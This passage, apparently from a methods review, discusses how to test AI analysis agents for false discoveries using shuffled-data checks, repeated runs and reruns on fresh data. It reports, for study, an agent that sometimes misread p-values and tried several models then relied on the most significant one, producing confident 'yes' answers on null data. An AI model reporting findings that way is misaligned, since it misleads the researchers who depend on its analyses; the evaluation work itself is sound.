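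In both sets of runs, the researchers also made small changes that should not affect a competent analyst. They added irrelevant columns, replaced or shuffled the column names, or opened the question with a strong belief that the answer was yes or no. They then applied two checks:

- The Yes check asks whether the agent's average answer on the real data is significantly above 50.
- The Overlap check compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of answers are entirely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. An overlap below 0.2 passes.

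| Result | Data sets | Average answer, real data | Average answer, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 5 | 53 to 94 | 7 to 30 |
| Passed only the Yes check | 1 | 56 | 17 |
| Failed both checks | 5 | 21 to 34 | 21 to 32 |

On shuffled data, Codex usually answered no, doing much better than Gunsilius and colleagues' agent. But the prompts differed. Codex had a fixed question and was told to take statistical significance into account, while the other agent could choose its outcome and had to produce a compelling finding. A null-data check therefore tests an agent together with its prompt, and a good result under one prompt does not carry over to another.

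The agent sometimes found strong relationships in the shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues traced most of these answers to two faults. In some, the agent misread the statistics, as when it gave a score of 80 to a claim whose tests had p-values of 0.78 and 0.87. In others, it tried several models and relied on the most significant. One question, for example, was whether children's tendency to follow the majority varies with culture and age. The agent found nothing for age or for whether children copied others at all, but it answered 70 because some differences between sites were significant, with a smallest p-value of about 0.006.

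At least one run gave a yes for each of the 11 data sets. For the five that failed both checks, the agent's average answer was already no, so the checks mainly protect against relying on a single run. Eight data sets settled into their final category within five to ten runs. Of the three borderline ones, one took about 15 runs, another more than 50 and the third about 100. The data set that failed only the Overlap check was used to test whether smaller classes go with better results in Californian schools. Its overlap was 0.28, against 0.10 for a question about mortgages that passed with a slightly lower average answer, so the verdict depends partly on where the researchers put the threshold.

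A second agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true figures on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, so asking an agent how sure it is does not replace rerunning the analysis.

Shuffling every column also destroys relationships in the data, such as the one between age and years of marriage, so an agent might notice that something is wrong and become more cautious. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest nulls that keep this structure. They also point out that the agent's training data may have included these well-known data sets. Even if an agent reports no false support in 20 null runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes 59 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, which would cost about $100 at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues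 paid.

### Rerunning the winner on fresh data

When new data are available, testing the top attempt on them once is usually better than any correction. If one of the agent's 100 attempts is truly 2.5 points better than the baseline and the other 99 are no better, the good attempt gets the top score about half the time. After correction, it needs a lead of 3.3 points to be significant, which it reaches in about 21% of searches. If the researcher instead reruns the top attempt on new data, a lead of 1.6 points is enough, because this is a single planned test. The good attempt then gets the top score and passes the rerun in about 40% of searches. Both methods keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the rerun doesn't require an accurate count of the attempts.

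There must be enough fresh data to show a difference. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* held back 20 tasks to test its agent's revisions, and the margin of error on each score was about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lucky selection seemed to account for 0.11 of the chosen revision's lead on the training tasks, but the uncertainty range was −0.08 to 0.33. The paper estimates that confirming the effect would take about 60 tasks.

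Sometimes there is little fresh data to test a result on. Gençay calculates that confirming a moderately good trading strategy can take decades of new prices, unless it trades in many markets at once. A report on such a strategy has to rely on the number of attempts and a correction for them, or on e-values, which already account for the failed tests if the agent omits none. An m-value would show how unusual the chosen analysis is, but not whether the result is due to chance in the data.

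The log should also include these reruns because, as Shin warned, a held-out set becomes part of the search once a researcher uses it to revise the method.
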